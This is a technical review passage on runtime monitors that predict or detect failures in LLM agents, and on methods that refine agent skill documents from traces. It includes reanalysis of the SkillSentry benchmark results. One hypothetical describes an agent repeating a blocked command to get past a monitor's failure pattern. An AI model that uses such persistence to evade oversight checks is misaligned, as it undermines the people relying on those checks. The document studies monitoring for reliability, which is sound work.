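ProbGuard then calculates the chance of never reaching the bad state. This chance is 1 from Harmonized and 0 from Faulty. If x is the chance from Mixed, then

x = (13/23)x + (7/23) × 1 + (3/23) × 0,

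which gives x = 0.7.

Finally, the monitor intervenes if this number is below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.8, it would intervene at the start of every run with mixed data, although 70% of those runs would have avoided the mistake. With θ = 0.5, it would intervene only once the run reached Faulty, when the agent had already made the mistake.

More questions could separate these runs, such as whether the agent has looked at the dates in each file. But each added question can double the number of states, and each state needs enough examples. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned the ProbGuard models from 30 traces per scenario or task. They calculate that they would need between 185 and 1,016 traces to be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. This calculation also assumes that the states capture everything that matters about the run so far.

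Their first test used Apollo, a self-driving system that is not based on a language model. They measured how far in advance the monitor warned of a collision or traffic violation in seven simulated scenarios, and how often it raised an alarm on safe drives.

| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives | Median warning time | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.2 s | 0.01–15.8 s |
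| 0.5 | 75% | 9.3 s | 0.01–23.0 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 15.8 s | 0.8–38.7 s |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, therefore comes from a setting that also flagged every safe drive, which means an alarm at that setting doesn't help distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

The second test used a household agent built on GPT-4o mini. When the monitor predicted danger, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the prompt.

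| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop at θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop at θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn at θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behavior, but more than four fifths of the tasks the agent would have completed went unfinished. Warning the agent at the same threshold kept most of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. A false alarm does less harm as a warning because the agent can read it and continue.

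*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary reliability. It keeps updating its model as the agent works and calculates the chance of success and the expected number of remaining steps. A program-repair agent stuck in a loop would have a high expected number of steps, and the monitor could end the run when that number exceeds a set limit. The model separates the agent's choices, such as running tests, from their results, such as whether the tests pass. The calculated chance of success is the highest that any sequence of choices could achieve, so an agent that chooses badly may do much worse. Koohestani built a working prototype but does not report how often it detects failures or raises false alarms.

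### Judging the whole trajectory

Anomaly detectors do not need a written rule for each skill. They learn from examples what normal or faulty runs look like.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal sequences of agent steps. The network learned to match each sequence to its task and to reconstruct the sequence from a compressed summary. A poor match suggests the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests an odd order or an out-of-place step. GPT-5 created faulty examples for testing by inserting one to three invalid steps into normal sequences. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searches for new apps to download.

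On these examples, the detector caught 91% of the faulty sequences, and 94% of its alarms were correct. It takes 32 milliseconds per sequence, compared with more than half a second for the language models Advani tested as judges. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures of accuracy, fell from 0.96 on sequences of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on those with more than 10. Advani also reports that the detector caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections. But neither collection contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

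Even the better-tested figures depend on how common faults are. They imply that the detector flags about 5% of normal sequences. If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, it would catch about 45 of them but also flag about 50 normal runs, so about half of its alarms would be false.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a detector that also identifies the first wrong step, so the agent can go back to just before it. They made more than 60,000 examples, half of them faulty, by altering one step of a good run and having a language model continue from there. The faults include outright errors, loops, needless detours and continuing after the task is finished. The detector is a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the trace at fixed intervals.

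The trained detector caught about 82% of the faulty runs but identified the faulty step in only 54% of cases. Similar models without this training scored less than 10%. When the training data contained no household tasks, the detector still caught faults in those tasks well but located only 38% of them. If the detector names a step that comes after the real mistake, going back to that step leaves the mistake in place.

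A run can be unusual without being wrong, for instance when an agent finds a valid new method. For skills, the bigger problem is that a wrong run may look normal. A run with λ = 100, for example, contains the same steps as a correct one.

### Early warnings and accurate ones

An early warning leaves more time to correct a run but is based on less evidence. In Lee's study of repeated runs, successful and failed runs did not differ measurably in which tools they used during the first half. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) therefore compares detectors across a range of settings, from early and error-prone to late and accurate, instead of giving each a single score.

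A run that fails at step 30 may have been correct for its first 20 steps. A detector trained to treat the whole run as a failure will therefore learn to flag good actions. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) avoids this by treating a run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent does not correct.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm during a run. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks would flag 64% of good runs at least once. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a statistical test that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however many times the monitor checks. Its users can limit the share of missed failures instead.

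Detecting loops involves the same trade-off. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose counting the remaining work, such as unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and raising an alarm if the count does not fall over a set number of steps. A lower step limit catches loops sooner but also flags an agent that needs many steps for one hard subtask. The paper reports no experiments with this method.

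The best threshold depends on what the monitor does when it raises an alarm. Let P be the chance that the run will succeed if left alone, G the average gain from intervening in a run that would fail, and C the cost of disturbing one that would succeed. Intervening is worthwhile when (1 − P)G > PC, or

P < G / (G + C).

If a hint helps a failing run nine times as much as it harms a good one, the monitor should give the hint whenever P is below 0.9. If stopping a failing run saves only a quarter of the value of a completed task, the monitor should stop the run only when P is below 0.2. In the detrending example P is 0.7, so the monitor should give a hint and let the run continue.

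Prediction adds little when a rule can block the faulty command itself, such as filtering before harmonizing. It is more useful when no single action is clearly wrong, for example when an agent keeps searching without making progress.

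## Refining guidance and skills from traces

Much of the guidance that SkillSentry gives an agent comes from earlier runs of the same skill. Other systems use earlier runs to edit the skill document itself. Either way, the system has to separate lessons that will help on new tasks from what happened by chance in a single run.

### How SkillSentry learns from earlier runs

Lu and colleagues call the component that studies traces the miner. It uses GPT-5.4, and it starts from the current guidance and a set of traces that a verifier has marked as successes or failures. It works in five stages:

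1. It extracts patterns by matching the actions in each trace to steps of the skill, based on their purpose, inputs, outputs and order. Actions from successful runs become patterns for recognizing a step. Actions that seem to have contributed to a failure become failure patterns, each with a reason.
2. It summarizes each trace, listing the steps the agent carried out, the steps it skipped, the actions that fit no step, the step that may have caused a failure, and the result.
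3. It compares the current hints and patterns with this evidence and gives each field of the guidance one of four labels.
4. It edits the fields that need a change.
5. It validates the new guidance. Every entry must belong to an existing step, every pattern must be well formed, and no entries may duplicate or contradict each other. As with the parser, any errors go back for revision.

The labels determine the edits:

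| Label | Meaning | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | The field discourages actions that appear in successful runs | Relax or remove the content |
| Too weak | The field misses risky actions that appear in failed runs | Add content or strengthen it |
| Lacking coverage | The step has too few actions for the monitor to track it | Add patterns or hints |
| Fine | The field fits the evidence | None |

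The miner fills in only the actions, hints and failure patterns. The steps and their order come from the skill document, so if the parser left out frequency harmonization, the miner could not add it back, however many failed runs it processed.

The verifier also labels each run as a whole, so the miner has to judge which actions mattered. Suppose every successful run happened to print the first rows of the data while harmonizing it. The miner might list printing as a separate required action, and the monitor would then treat harmonization as incomplete whenever an agent skipped printing.

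### One update to the detrending guidance

An invented example, based on the two detrending failures that Lu and colleagues describe, shows a full update. The guidance starts with only what the parser took from the skill document. Three runs then arrive, each of which has to compare a monthly series with a quarterly one:

| Run | What the agent did | Skipped step | Step blamed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
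| 1 | Averaged the monthly data into quarters and filtered with λ = 1600 | None | None | Pass |
| 2 | Went straight from loading the data to converting them to real terms | Harmonize | Harmonize | Fail |
| 3 | Harmonized the data but filtered with λ = 100 | None | Filter | Fail |

The harmonization step has no patterns yet, so the miner labels it as lacking coverage. Run 2 contains no faulty command to record, because its mistake was omitting a step. The fix comes from run 1, which contains an example of harmonization. Once the monitor can recognize both harmonization and the conversion that follows, it can block any conversion attempted before harmonization.

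The new content for the harmonization step could be:

```
step_id: harmonize_frequency
logical_actions:
    action_id: match_frequency
    patterns:                          # added from run 1
        tool: Bash
        command_match: resample\(
```

Run 3 does contain a faulty command. The miner labels the filtering step's warnings and failure patterns as too weak. It adds a warning about the annual value and a failure pattern for λ = 100. Both additions appear in the invented filtering entry shown earlier. The action pattern in that entry would come from run 1.

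These entries pass validation, and SkillSentry uses them in the next runs. It does not first test whether they help.

Now suppose a later task uses annual data. The failure pattern blocks the agent's correct choice of λ = 100, the agent repeats the choice to get past the pattern, and the run passes. The pattern then counts as too strict, but the miner cannot make it block only the wrong uses, because the command does not show the frequency of the data. If the miner removes the pattern, quarterly runs lose their protection. If it keeps the pattern and only clarifies the reason, every annual run has to get past one refusal.

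In their experiments, Lu and colleagues repeat this cycle ten times with five new requests each time, and most of the improvement comes early.

### Editing the skill document itself

A revised SKILL.md file needs no hooks and works in any product that supports skills. But as WorldBuilder013 and Li point out, the model still makes every control decision, so it can deviate from the improved file too. Three methods differ in how they select which revisions to keep.

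*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to Du and Pinckney's chip-design system of the same name, runs an agent on a set of tasks, then has a model study each trace separately and propose a patch to the skill. For a failed run, the model can open the agent's files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. It discards failures that it cannot explain. The system then merges the patches in groups until one remains, keeping changes that recur across many patches and dropping one-off changes. It checks the format of the result but, by default, does not test it on other tasks.

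Ni and colleagues used 200 spreadsheet tasks to revise Anthropic's spreadsheet skill and another 200 to test it. The pass rate of Qwen3.5-122B rose from 48.3% with the original skill to 69.8% with a revised version. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B did worse with Anthropic's skill (9.7%) than with no skill (19.0%), but it reached 29.7% with a version revised from its own runs. Some revisions lowered scores on other tasks; when the larger model revised the skill from its successful runs alone, its score on a separate set of questions about tables fell by 10.4 points.

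*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds a test before each revision is accepted. In the default setup, the agent runs a batch of 40 tasks, and a second model analyzes the scored traces in groups of eight. The second model proposes and ranks edits that add, delete or replace passages, and the system applies at most four. The agent then runs the revised skill on separate validation tasks, and the system keeps the revision only if the score improves. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five methods of this kind, an edit to existing text must also match exactly one passage in the document. The system shows the second model recently rejected edits and the drop in score they caused, so that it does not propose them again.

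Few revisions pass this test. SkillOpt accepted between one and four on each of six benchmarks, but a single revision can be large. On a benchmark of questions about office documents, the only accepted revision expanded the skill from 145 to 883 tokens.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for improving prompts, which also works on skill documents. The method uses the evaluator's score and any text the evaluator produces, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet criteria. A model reads this feedback with the traces from a small batch of tasks and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and runs it on a larger validation set.

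GEPA builds on versions that scored highest on at least one validation task, favoring those that did so on many, so it does not always choose the version with the best average. If one version of the detrending instructions worked best on quarterly data and another on annual data, both could serve as starting points. At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the validation set. With the small model Qwen3 8B, it outperformed a reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average across six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer runs.

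Yang and colleagues compared all three methods on GPT-5.5, without an agent harness such as Codex. The table shows the results on three of their six benchmarks and the average of all six.

| Source of the skill | Spreadsheets | Office documents | Research mathematics | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 41.8% | 33.1% | 37.6% | 58.8% |
| Human expert | 72.9% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 73.7% |
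| Trace2Skill | 49.6% | 65.7% | 52.0% | 71.3% |
| GEPA | 73.6% | 63.9% | 43.2% | 73.4% |
| SkillOpt | 80.7% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 82.3% |

SkillOpt's headline gain of 23.5 points is relative to having no skill. It beat the expert's skill by 8.6 points, while Trace2Skill and GEPA did slightly worse than the expert's skill on average. SkillOpt's developers ran this comparison themselves, and on three benchmarks its scores equal the best results from their tuning experiments. The default settings scored up to 5.6 points lower. If the developers chose the settings after seeing the test scores, the gain is overstated by about 1.5 points on the six-benchmark average.

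These are also average scores, so they do not show whether an agent with a revised skill passes the same task every time.

### Why a lesson needs testing on other tasks

Suppose an agent fails a task on quarterly data because it used λ = 100, and a model adds "Always set λ to 1600" to the skill. The agent would now pass the same task, which would seem to confirm the rule. But the rule would also make the agent fail on annual data, a failure that the old skill avoided. A validation set could expose this problem only if it included annual tasks.

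Learning from more runs makes such lessons less likely. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, concludes that reliable revision depends on patterns that recur across several traces. SkillOpt's results support this. When Yang and colleagues gave it one training task instead of the full training set, its score fell from 78.0% to 47.5% on spreadsheets and from 70.5% to 59.1% on mathematics.

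Even recurring lessons can interfere with each other. Ni and colleagues tried adding patches one at a time, always choosing the patch that scored best on 32 validation tasks. The gains soon stalled, partly because patches that fixed some tasks broke others, and the result stayed below that of merging all the patches. A more thorough search over combinations of patches improved most scores, but it required running the agent on the validation tasks for every combination.

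HEXIS replays all previously accepted traces before it accepts a change to a compiled skill, so that the change does not break paths that worked before. Validation tasks instead test whether a change helps on tasks it was not based on.

Validation scores are also noisy. Suppose each of 40 validation tasks has a 70% chance of passing, independently on every run. A revision with no effect would beat the old score about 45% of the time, and one that lowered the true pass rate by five points would do so about 27% of the time. With 140 tasks, the size of one of SkillOpt's validation sets, the harmful revision would beat the old score about 17% of the time. Many tasks have more predictable outcomes, which reduces the risk. Yang and colleagues measure the final skill on a third set of tasks, so lucky validation scores do not inflate the reported results. But their main ablations do not include a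 version without the validation test, so it is unclear how much that test contributes.

### Using stability to choose between skills

Running each validation task several times reduces the noise and also shows how steadily an agent performs with a skill. Du and Pinckney use this in their chip-design system, where most early runs fail and many skills therefore tie at a pass rate of zero. They give each run a progress score between 0 and 1, based on signs such as how many tests the design passes and whether it compiles. They then calculate the stability of a skill as

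1 − min(1, σ/0.30),

where σ is the standard deviation of the progress scores across repeated runs. Suppose four runs with one skill all score 0.5, while four runs with another score 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Both skills average 0.5, but the first has a stability of 1 and the second a stability of 0.

Du and Pinckney treat this number as a diagnostic that favors the steadier of two skills with equal pass rates. Their selection formula instead uses a related quantity, the average progress minus 1.96σ/√R, where R is the number of runs. This quantity is 0.5 for the first skill and about 0.21 for the second. The formula gives progress so little weight that one more passed run always outweighs any difference in progress. As with outcome consistency, a skill also has a stability of 1 if the agent gets stuck with the same progress in every run.

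They tested the system on eight tasks that their original agent had failed in all 32 runs. With evolving skills, the agent passed 27.0% of 640 runs and solved three tasks at least once. When it could also request limited feedback from the verifier while working, it passed 33.6% and solved six. Each task had its own skill, and the results come from the same runs that the system used to improve the skills, so they do not show whether the skills work on new tasks or whether choosing the steadier skill makes later runs more consistent.

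### When no verifier is available

SkillSentry, Trace2Skill, SkillOpt and GEPA all require some measure of how well a run went. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to build a verifier for each new kind of task, and suggest using a language model as a judge instead.

A judge's mistakes matter more as the agent improves. Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. If the agent passes 60% of its runs, about one in seven of the runs labeled as failures actually succeeded. If it passes 95%, about two thirds of the runs labeled as failures actually succeeded, and the miner would draw most of its failure patterns from successful runs.

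*MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested revision without a verifier. The system turns public how-to guides into skills. After each attempt at a task, the model that acted as the agent reads the trace, diagnoses what went wrong and edits the skill. On tasks in desktop programs, Minecraft and card games, six models scored on average between 12.8 and 25.3 points higher than without the guides.

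In Minecraft, the models averaged 43.9% with the first draft of the skills and 66.1% after up to five attempts with revisions in between. Some of this increase may come from the extra attempts, but with the same number of attempts, two of the models did worse in Minecraft and desktop programs when they kept the diagnoses as notes instead of editing the skill.

Later revisions sometimes undid earlier gains in score, so the system stops when the model judges that an attempt has probably succeeded. Che and colleagues included only tasks whose outcome an agent can infer from what it sees. The detrending task would be harder to judge this way, since a wrong correlation looks as plausible as a correct one.

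### Rewriting a skill without any feedback

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) told six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to find problems in expert-written skills and improve the text without even traces to guide them. The models saw only the skill and a one-sentence description of its topic. Each model rewrote each skill 30 times, starting every round from its previous version, and then worked as an agent using the result.

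Rewriting the skills lowered performance on all three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate started at 40.2%. It was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after 30, when it stood at 25.7%. Every model had lost at least 10 points by then. On a set of logic questions, the models did no better with the rewritten skills than with no skill. On medical calculations, they scored 78.7% with the rewritten skills and 81.1% without any.

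#### What the rewrites removed

To find out why, Guo and colleagues gave each model only the topic and asked it to write ten skills without seeing the expert's version. These skills show what the model tends to write by itself, which the researchers call its prior. They then split the expert skills into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and code blocks, and had GPT-5.6-Luna check which items remained after the rewriting.

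After 30 rounds, the models had kept 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of their own skills, but only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. For the detrending skill, a model would probably write "take logarithms before filtering" without help. It would be less likely to produce a warning about an unusual column in a particular data file, so that warning would be more likely to disappear. Lost items of this kind rarely came back. On SkillsBench, the final version contained only 6% of those the first rewrite had removed.

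GPT-5.6-Luna counted an item as lost if the rewrite weakened or changed it, even for the better. Losing an item was not necessarily harmful, so Guo and colleagues put lost items back and reran the agents. The table shows the average results on SkillsBench.

| Version of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| Restored: lost items that the model had written in at least one of its own skills | 30.1% |
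| Restored: lost items that the model had written in none of them | 34.5% |
| Restored: all lost items | 35.8% |

Restoring the items the model never wrote by itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. In a separate test with two models, the researchers deleted about a quarter of the original skill. Deleting items the model never wrote by itself lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting a similar number of words from the other items raised it by 0.6 points. The difference between the two deletions is only nine of 174 runs, so this test is weaker evidence than the restoration.

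The same thing happened with written customer service policies. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 72.6% of tasks with the original policies and 18.9% after 30 rewrites. Restoring the lost items that were outside the model's prior raised the pass rate to 37.8%, while restoring the other lost items made almost no difference.

#### Lost ability as well as lost consistency

A worse skill could make an agent less consistent on tasks it can still do, or make it unable to do others at all. To separate these effects, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna at least 16 times on every SkillsBench task with each version of the skill. Its pass@16 fell from 75.3% with the original skill to 63.2% with the rewritten one. The model passed 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one, and the reverse was true for only two. With the rewritten skill, a monitor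 that helps an agent repeat its own successes would have none to use on those 14 tasks.

This study tests rewriting without outcomes, so it does not refute methods that use verifiers, such as SkillOpt, but it does suggest a risk for them. Guo and colleagues point out that a rewrite can succeed on the tasks used to evaluate it and still lose knowledge that other tasks need. For example, a rule for a rare data format could disappear without lowering the validation score if no validation task uses that format.

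#### Marking what the model would leave out

Guo and colleagues also propose a remedy, SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's wording unchanged. It tags each item that appears in none of the model's ten skills. It also adds an instruction at the top for the agent to copy the details of the tagged items into its plan instead of replacing them with a generic approach. This takes 21 model calls per skill, but no test runs or verifier.

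On SkillsBench, SkillDiff raised the average pass rate by 4.8 points over the unmarked skill, and all six models improved, by 1.1 to 12.6 points. Each model ran each of the 87 tasks once per version, so the smallest gain amounts to one more task passed. Guo and colleagues did not compare SkillDiff with tags on randomly chosen items or with the note alone. Part of the gain may come from telling the agent to follow the skill closely, regardless of which items are tagged.

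## What the SkillSentry experiments show

Lu and colleagues tested SkillSentry on 15 skills and found that agents passed 77.7% of runs with it and 62.6% without it. The gain looks real, but their tables suggest that most of it came from requests the agents usually or always failed without SkillSentry, not from preventing occasional lapses on requests they could already handle.

### How the test was set up

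The skills come from SkillsBench. Lu and colleagues wanted skills that agents could already use, so they ran each of the 87 tasks five times with four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They kept a skill only if every pair passed its task at least once. Fifteen skills qualified, including the one for detrending economic data.

One pass in five attempts is an easy requirement to meet. An agent with a 12% chance of success on each attempt would meet it almost half the time (1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%), and Haiku 4.5 later scored 12% without the monitor on a skill for designing test signals for control systems. It is also unclear which documents the agents had, because Lu and colleagues describe each task as having one skill, while Guo and colleagues count 63 tasks with several.

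SkillsBench supplies only one request per task, so Lu and colleagues wrote seven variants of each by hand, changing details such as the inputs and adapting the verifier. GPT-5.4 then paraphrased each of the eight versions nine times, which gave 80 requests per skill. They used five versions (50 requests) for learning and the other three (30) for testing, so no test request was a paraphrase of a learning request. *Evolve Where It Matters* uses an easier test for its system, SkillPlumber. SkillPlumber revises a skill up to five times for one task and counts the task as solved as soon as one run passes, so a lucky run can count as an improvement.

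SkillSentry processed the learning requests in ten batches of five and updated its guidance after each batch. The agents then ran the 30 test requests five times with the final guidance. The 15 skills and four pairs gave 60 results, each with an average pass rate and standard deviation across the five evaluations.

### Success rates and costs

| Agent and model | Pass rate without SkillSentry | Pass rate with SkillSentry | Gain | Tokens per run, without and with |
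|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 57.2% | 74.1% | 16.9 points | 796,000 and 886,000 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 66.1% | 81.1% | 15.0 points | 1.30 and 1.38 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 60.4% | 75.2% | 14.8 points | 673,000 and 747,000 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.8% | 80.5% | 13.7 points | 757,000 and 804,000 |

Lu and colleagues report the average gain of 15.1 percentage points as 24.1%, which is its size relative to the original 62.6%. Relative gains look especially large for the hardest skills. For example, the 210.8% gain they report on the signal-design skill is Haiku 4.5's rise from 12.0% to 37.3%. They also report a 131.6% gain on a skill for calculating weighted GDP, but the largest gain for that skill in their table is 118.6%.

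All 60 pass rates improved, by between 2.0 and 30.6 points. The result for any single skill is uncertain because its 30 requests cover only three tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends treating such related questions as clusters. The overall average gain remains well above zero even under a strict version of this approach, which treats each skill as a single observation and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 19 points.

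The monitor added little overhead during a run. On average, agents took 7.8% more turns and used 8.7% more tokens, mainly because of the added hints and the replanning after a refusal. For Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, SkillSentry's own computation took about 0.8% of the running time. Because more runs succeeded, the number of tokens per successful run fell by 11% to 14%, depending on the pair.

These figures exclude learning, which took 50 runs for each skill and pair, plus GPT-5.4's analysis of the traces. An economist who used the detrending skill once a quarter would need more than 12 years to collect 50 runs, but most of the improvement came from the early batches.

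### Most failures were repeated failures

Lu and colleagues do not publish the outcome of each request, but their averages and standard deviations give some information about those outcomes. The calculations in this part are a reanalysis of their tables.

With Haiku 4.5 and no monitor, the detrending skill had an average pass rate of 61.3% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. To produce both numbers, the agent must have passed 18 of the 30 requests in three evaluations and 19 in the other two. With SkillSentry, it passed 27 in four evaluations and 26 in the fifth. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation without the monitor would have been about 8.9 points. The actual value was much smaller, which suggests that the agent failed mostly the same requests each time.

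The other results show the same pattern. Across all 60, the average standard deviation was 3.1 points without the monitor, or about one request in 30. With the monitor it was 1.8 points, or about half a request. If the outcomes of different requests are independent, the formula for the deviation of a benchmark score can be rearranged to give

average of p(1 − p) = 30σ²,

where p is the chance of passing a request and σ is the standard deviation. Averaging σ² over the results without the monitor gives a value of about 0.030 for p(1 − p).

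Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as 1 minus four times this value, which gives about 0.88 before any monitoring and 0.94 with SkillSentry. Dividing 0.030 by the failure rate of 37.4% gives the chance that a failed run would have passed if repeated, which is only about 8%.

The agents were already fairly steady compared with those in other studies. Bjarnason and colleagues observed standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, which would correspond to about 2.9 to 7.3 points on 30 similar tasks. The standard deviation in the SkillSentry experiments was 3.1 points, near the bottom of that range.

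This limits how much of the gain could have come from preventing occasional lapses. Eliminating every failure on requests that the agent passed at least half the time would have raised the average pass rate by at most 6 points (0.030 ÷ 0.5). At least 9 of the 15.1 points must therefore have come from requests that the agent failed more often than it passed, including those it always failed.

SkillSentry may still have been helping agents do things they were capable of, because the outcome seems to have depended on the wording. If an agent always passed or always failed all ten wordings of a task, it would pass 0, 10, 20 or 30 requests, but the agents passed 18 or 19. Across the 60 results without the monitor, the variance is about half the minimum it could be if every wording of a task had the same chance of passing. The agents therefore seem to have passed some wordings consistently and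 failed others consistently. An agent that chose λ = 100 whenever it read a particular wording would produce this pattern.

These calculations depend on the outcomes being independent. A temporary server problem that made several requests fail in the same evaluation would increase the standard deviation, so each request would be even more consistent than calculated here. But if something in the setup made the five evaluations artificially alike, the agents would look more consistent than they are.

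### How much steadier the agents became

Lu and colleagues report that the average standard deviation fell by 41.1% with SkillSentry. Twelve of the 60 SkillSentry results have a pass rate of 100%, so their standard deviation must be zero. Without these twelve, the reduction is about 30%.

Higher pass rates also tend to reduce the deviation when they remain below 100%, but this explains little of the remaining reduction. If all of a skill's requests were equally hard, the higher pass rates would have lowered the deviation in the other 48 results by only about 7%. The monitored agents therefore seem to have become steadier, although the absolute improvement was small because they varied little to begin with. The deviation rose in eight of the 60 results.

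### Whether the hints or the checks did the work

Lu and colleagues also tested three altered versions of SkillSentry. The table shows each version's results, averaged over the four pairs, and the share of the full gain that it kept.

| Version | Pass rate | Share of the full gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 62.6% | 0% | 3.1 points |
| Without hints on entering a step | 65.3% | 18% | 2.2 points |
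| Without failure patterns | 68.4% | 38% | 1.9 points |
| All guidance in the system prompt | 73.5% | 72% | 2.4 points |
| Full SkillSentry | 77.7% | 100% | 1.8 points |

The hints contribute most to the pass rate. Without them, SkillSentry's remaining checks raised it by only 2.7 points, though they still achieved about two thirds of the reduction in the standard deviation. Perhaps the checks mainly make runs more consistent, while the hints correct mistakes that an agent would otherwise repeat.

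The parts also seem to depend on each other. Removing the hints lowered performance by 12.4 points and removing the failure patterns lowered it by 9.3, and these drops add up to more than the whole gain. Lu and colleagues did not test removing the check on step order or the check on finishing, so how much either contributes is unknown, even though tracking the steps is the most distinctive part of the system.

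The version with all the guidance in the system prompt, which the model receives before it starts, kept 72% of the gain. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to delivering each hint at the relevant step. However, they do not make clear whether the monitor still blocked actions in this version. If it did, some of the 72% may have come from those checks. If it did not, text alone produced most of the improvement, and a developer might get a similar benefit by adding the same advice to SKILL.md.

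WorldBuilder013 and Li ran a clearer version of this test on HEXIS, using qwen3.6-flash. They gave the model the compiled program as written instructions, without enforcing them. Averaged over four benchmarks, the instructions scored about 3 points higher than the original skill, while running the program scored 20 points higher. The two results can both be right because HEXIS controls the agent much more tightly than SkillSentry does, but they show that the value of enforcement varies between systems.

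### Learning over time and transfer between models

Lu and colleagues measured how quickly the guidance improves by repeating the learning process five times, testing the agents after every batch and averaging the results. In the curve they show, for the detrending skill with Haiku 4.5, the pass rate rose by a relative 58.2% over ten batches. The largest gains came early, and the five repetitions' results became more alike. The main results give a relative gain of 45.7% for the same skill and model. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from a different starting point or from variation between the learning processes.

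The SkillSentry experiments also tested whether guidance learned with one model helps another model in the same agent. Opus 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5 each used guidance learned with the other, as did GPT-5.4 and the weaker GPT-5.2. Pass rates rose by 11.5% to 22.6% in relative terms, with larger gains for the weaker models.

Lu and colleagues report that borrowed guidance kept 94.2% of the pass rate achieved with a model's own guidance. This figure makes the benefit look larger than it is, because an agent with no guidance already reaches 80.6% by the same measure. A model's own guidance raised the pass rate by 15.1 percentage points, and borrowed guidance delivered about 10.6 of those, or 70%. That is still useful to a team that changes models often. The experiment did not test transfer between Claude Code and Codex, where the tools and commands differ and the action patterns might no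 longer match.

GPT-5.4 wrote the guidance for all four pairs, so part of the weaker models' gains may come from a stronger model's advice. That cannot explain the whole improvement, since GPT-5.4 itself gained 13.7 points.

### The missing comparisons

The agents without SkillSentry had only the original skill document, while SkillSentry had also learned from 50 runs. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of learning from traces with the benefit of monitoring a run. A further experiment could separate the two by using the same traces to rewrite the skill document and having an agent follow the new version without a monitor.

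Such a comparison can be simple. As a baseline for their trace-based method, Trace2Skill, Ni and colleagues gave a model a folder of traces marked as successes or failures and asked it to find general patterns and improve the spreadsheet skill. Lu and colleagues discuss Trace2Skill but do not compare SkillSentry with it. They say they left out safety monitors such as AgentSpec because those have different inputs and goals. That is reasonable, but it does not apply to methods that learn from the same traces and also aim to complete more tasks.

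The evidence on how much a rewritten document would help is mixed. In the HEXIS experiments, documents revised by SkillOpt raised qwen3.6-flash's average by about 6 points, compared with 20 for the compiled program. On the other hand, Guo and colleagues gained 4.8 points on SkillsBench just by marking passages of a skill, without using traces. Neither result shows how a rewritten document would perform on SkillSentry's test requests.

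The SkillSentry experiments also don't compare the method with retries. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* cites a study in which revising the harness did no better on a benchmark of command-line tasks than running the agent more times for the same budget. Retries would probably have helped less in the SkillSentry experiments. Retrying every failed request once would raise the average pass rate by an expected p(1 − p), estimated at 0.030, or about 3 points. Four retries could add at most 12 points. Retrying only the failures also requires a verifier for every new task, whereas SkillSentry needs one only while it learns.

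### Verifiers, narrow tasks and unmeasured adherence

Lu and colleagues did not test their suggestion that a language model could label the traces when no verifier is available. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem by creating skills from traces with and without outcome labels. Skills created without labels scored 3.1 points worse on the paper's benchmark, although the best approach depended on the business domain.

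The test requests also closely resembled the learning requests. For each skill, all eight tasks are versions of one SkillsBench task, and their verifiers are adapted from one program. Some hints may therefore have described conventions specific to those verifiers, such as how to format an output file. This would help on the test requests without making the agent better at the skill in general. Lu and colleagues do not report which kinds of mistakes the hints corrected.

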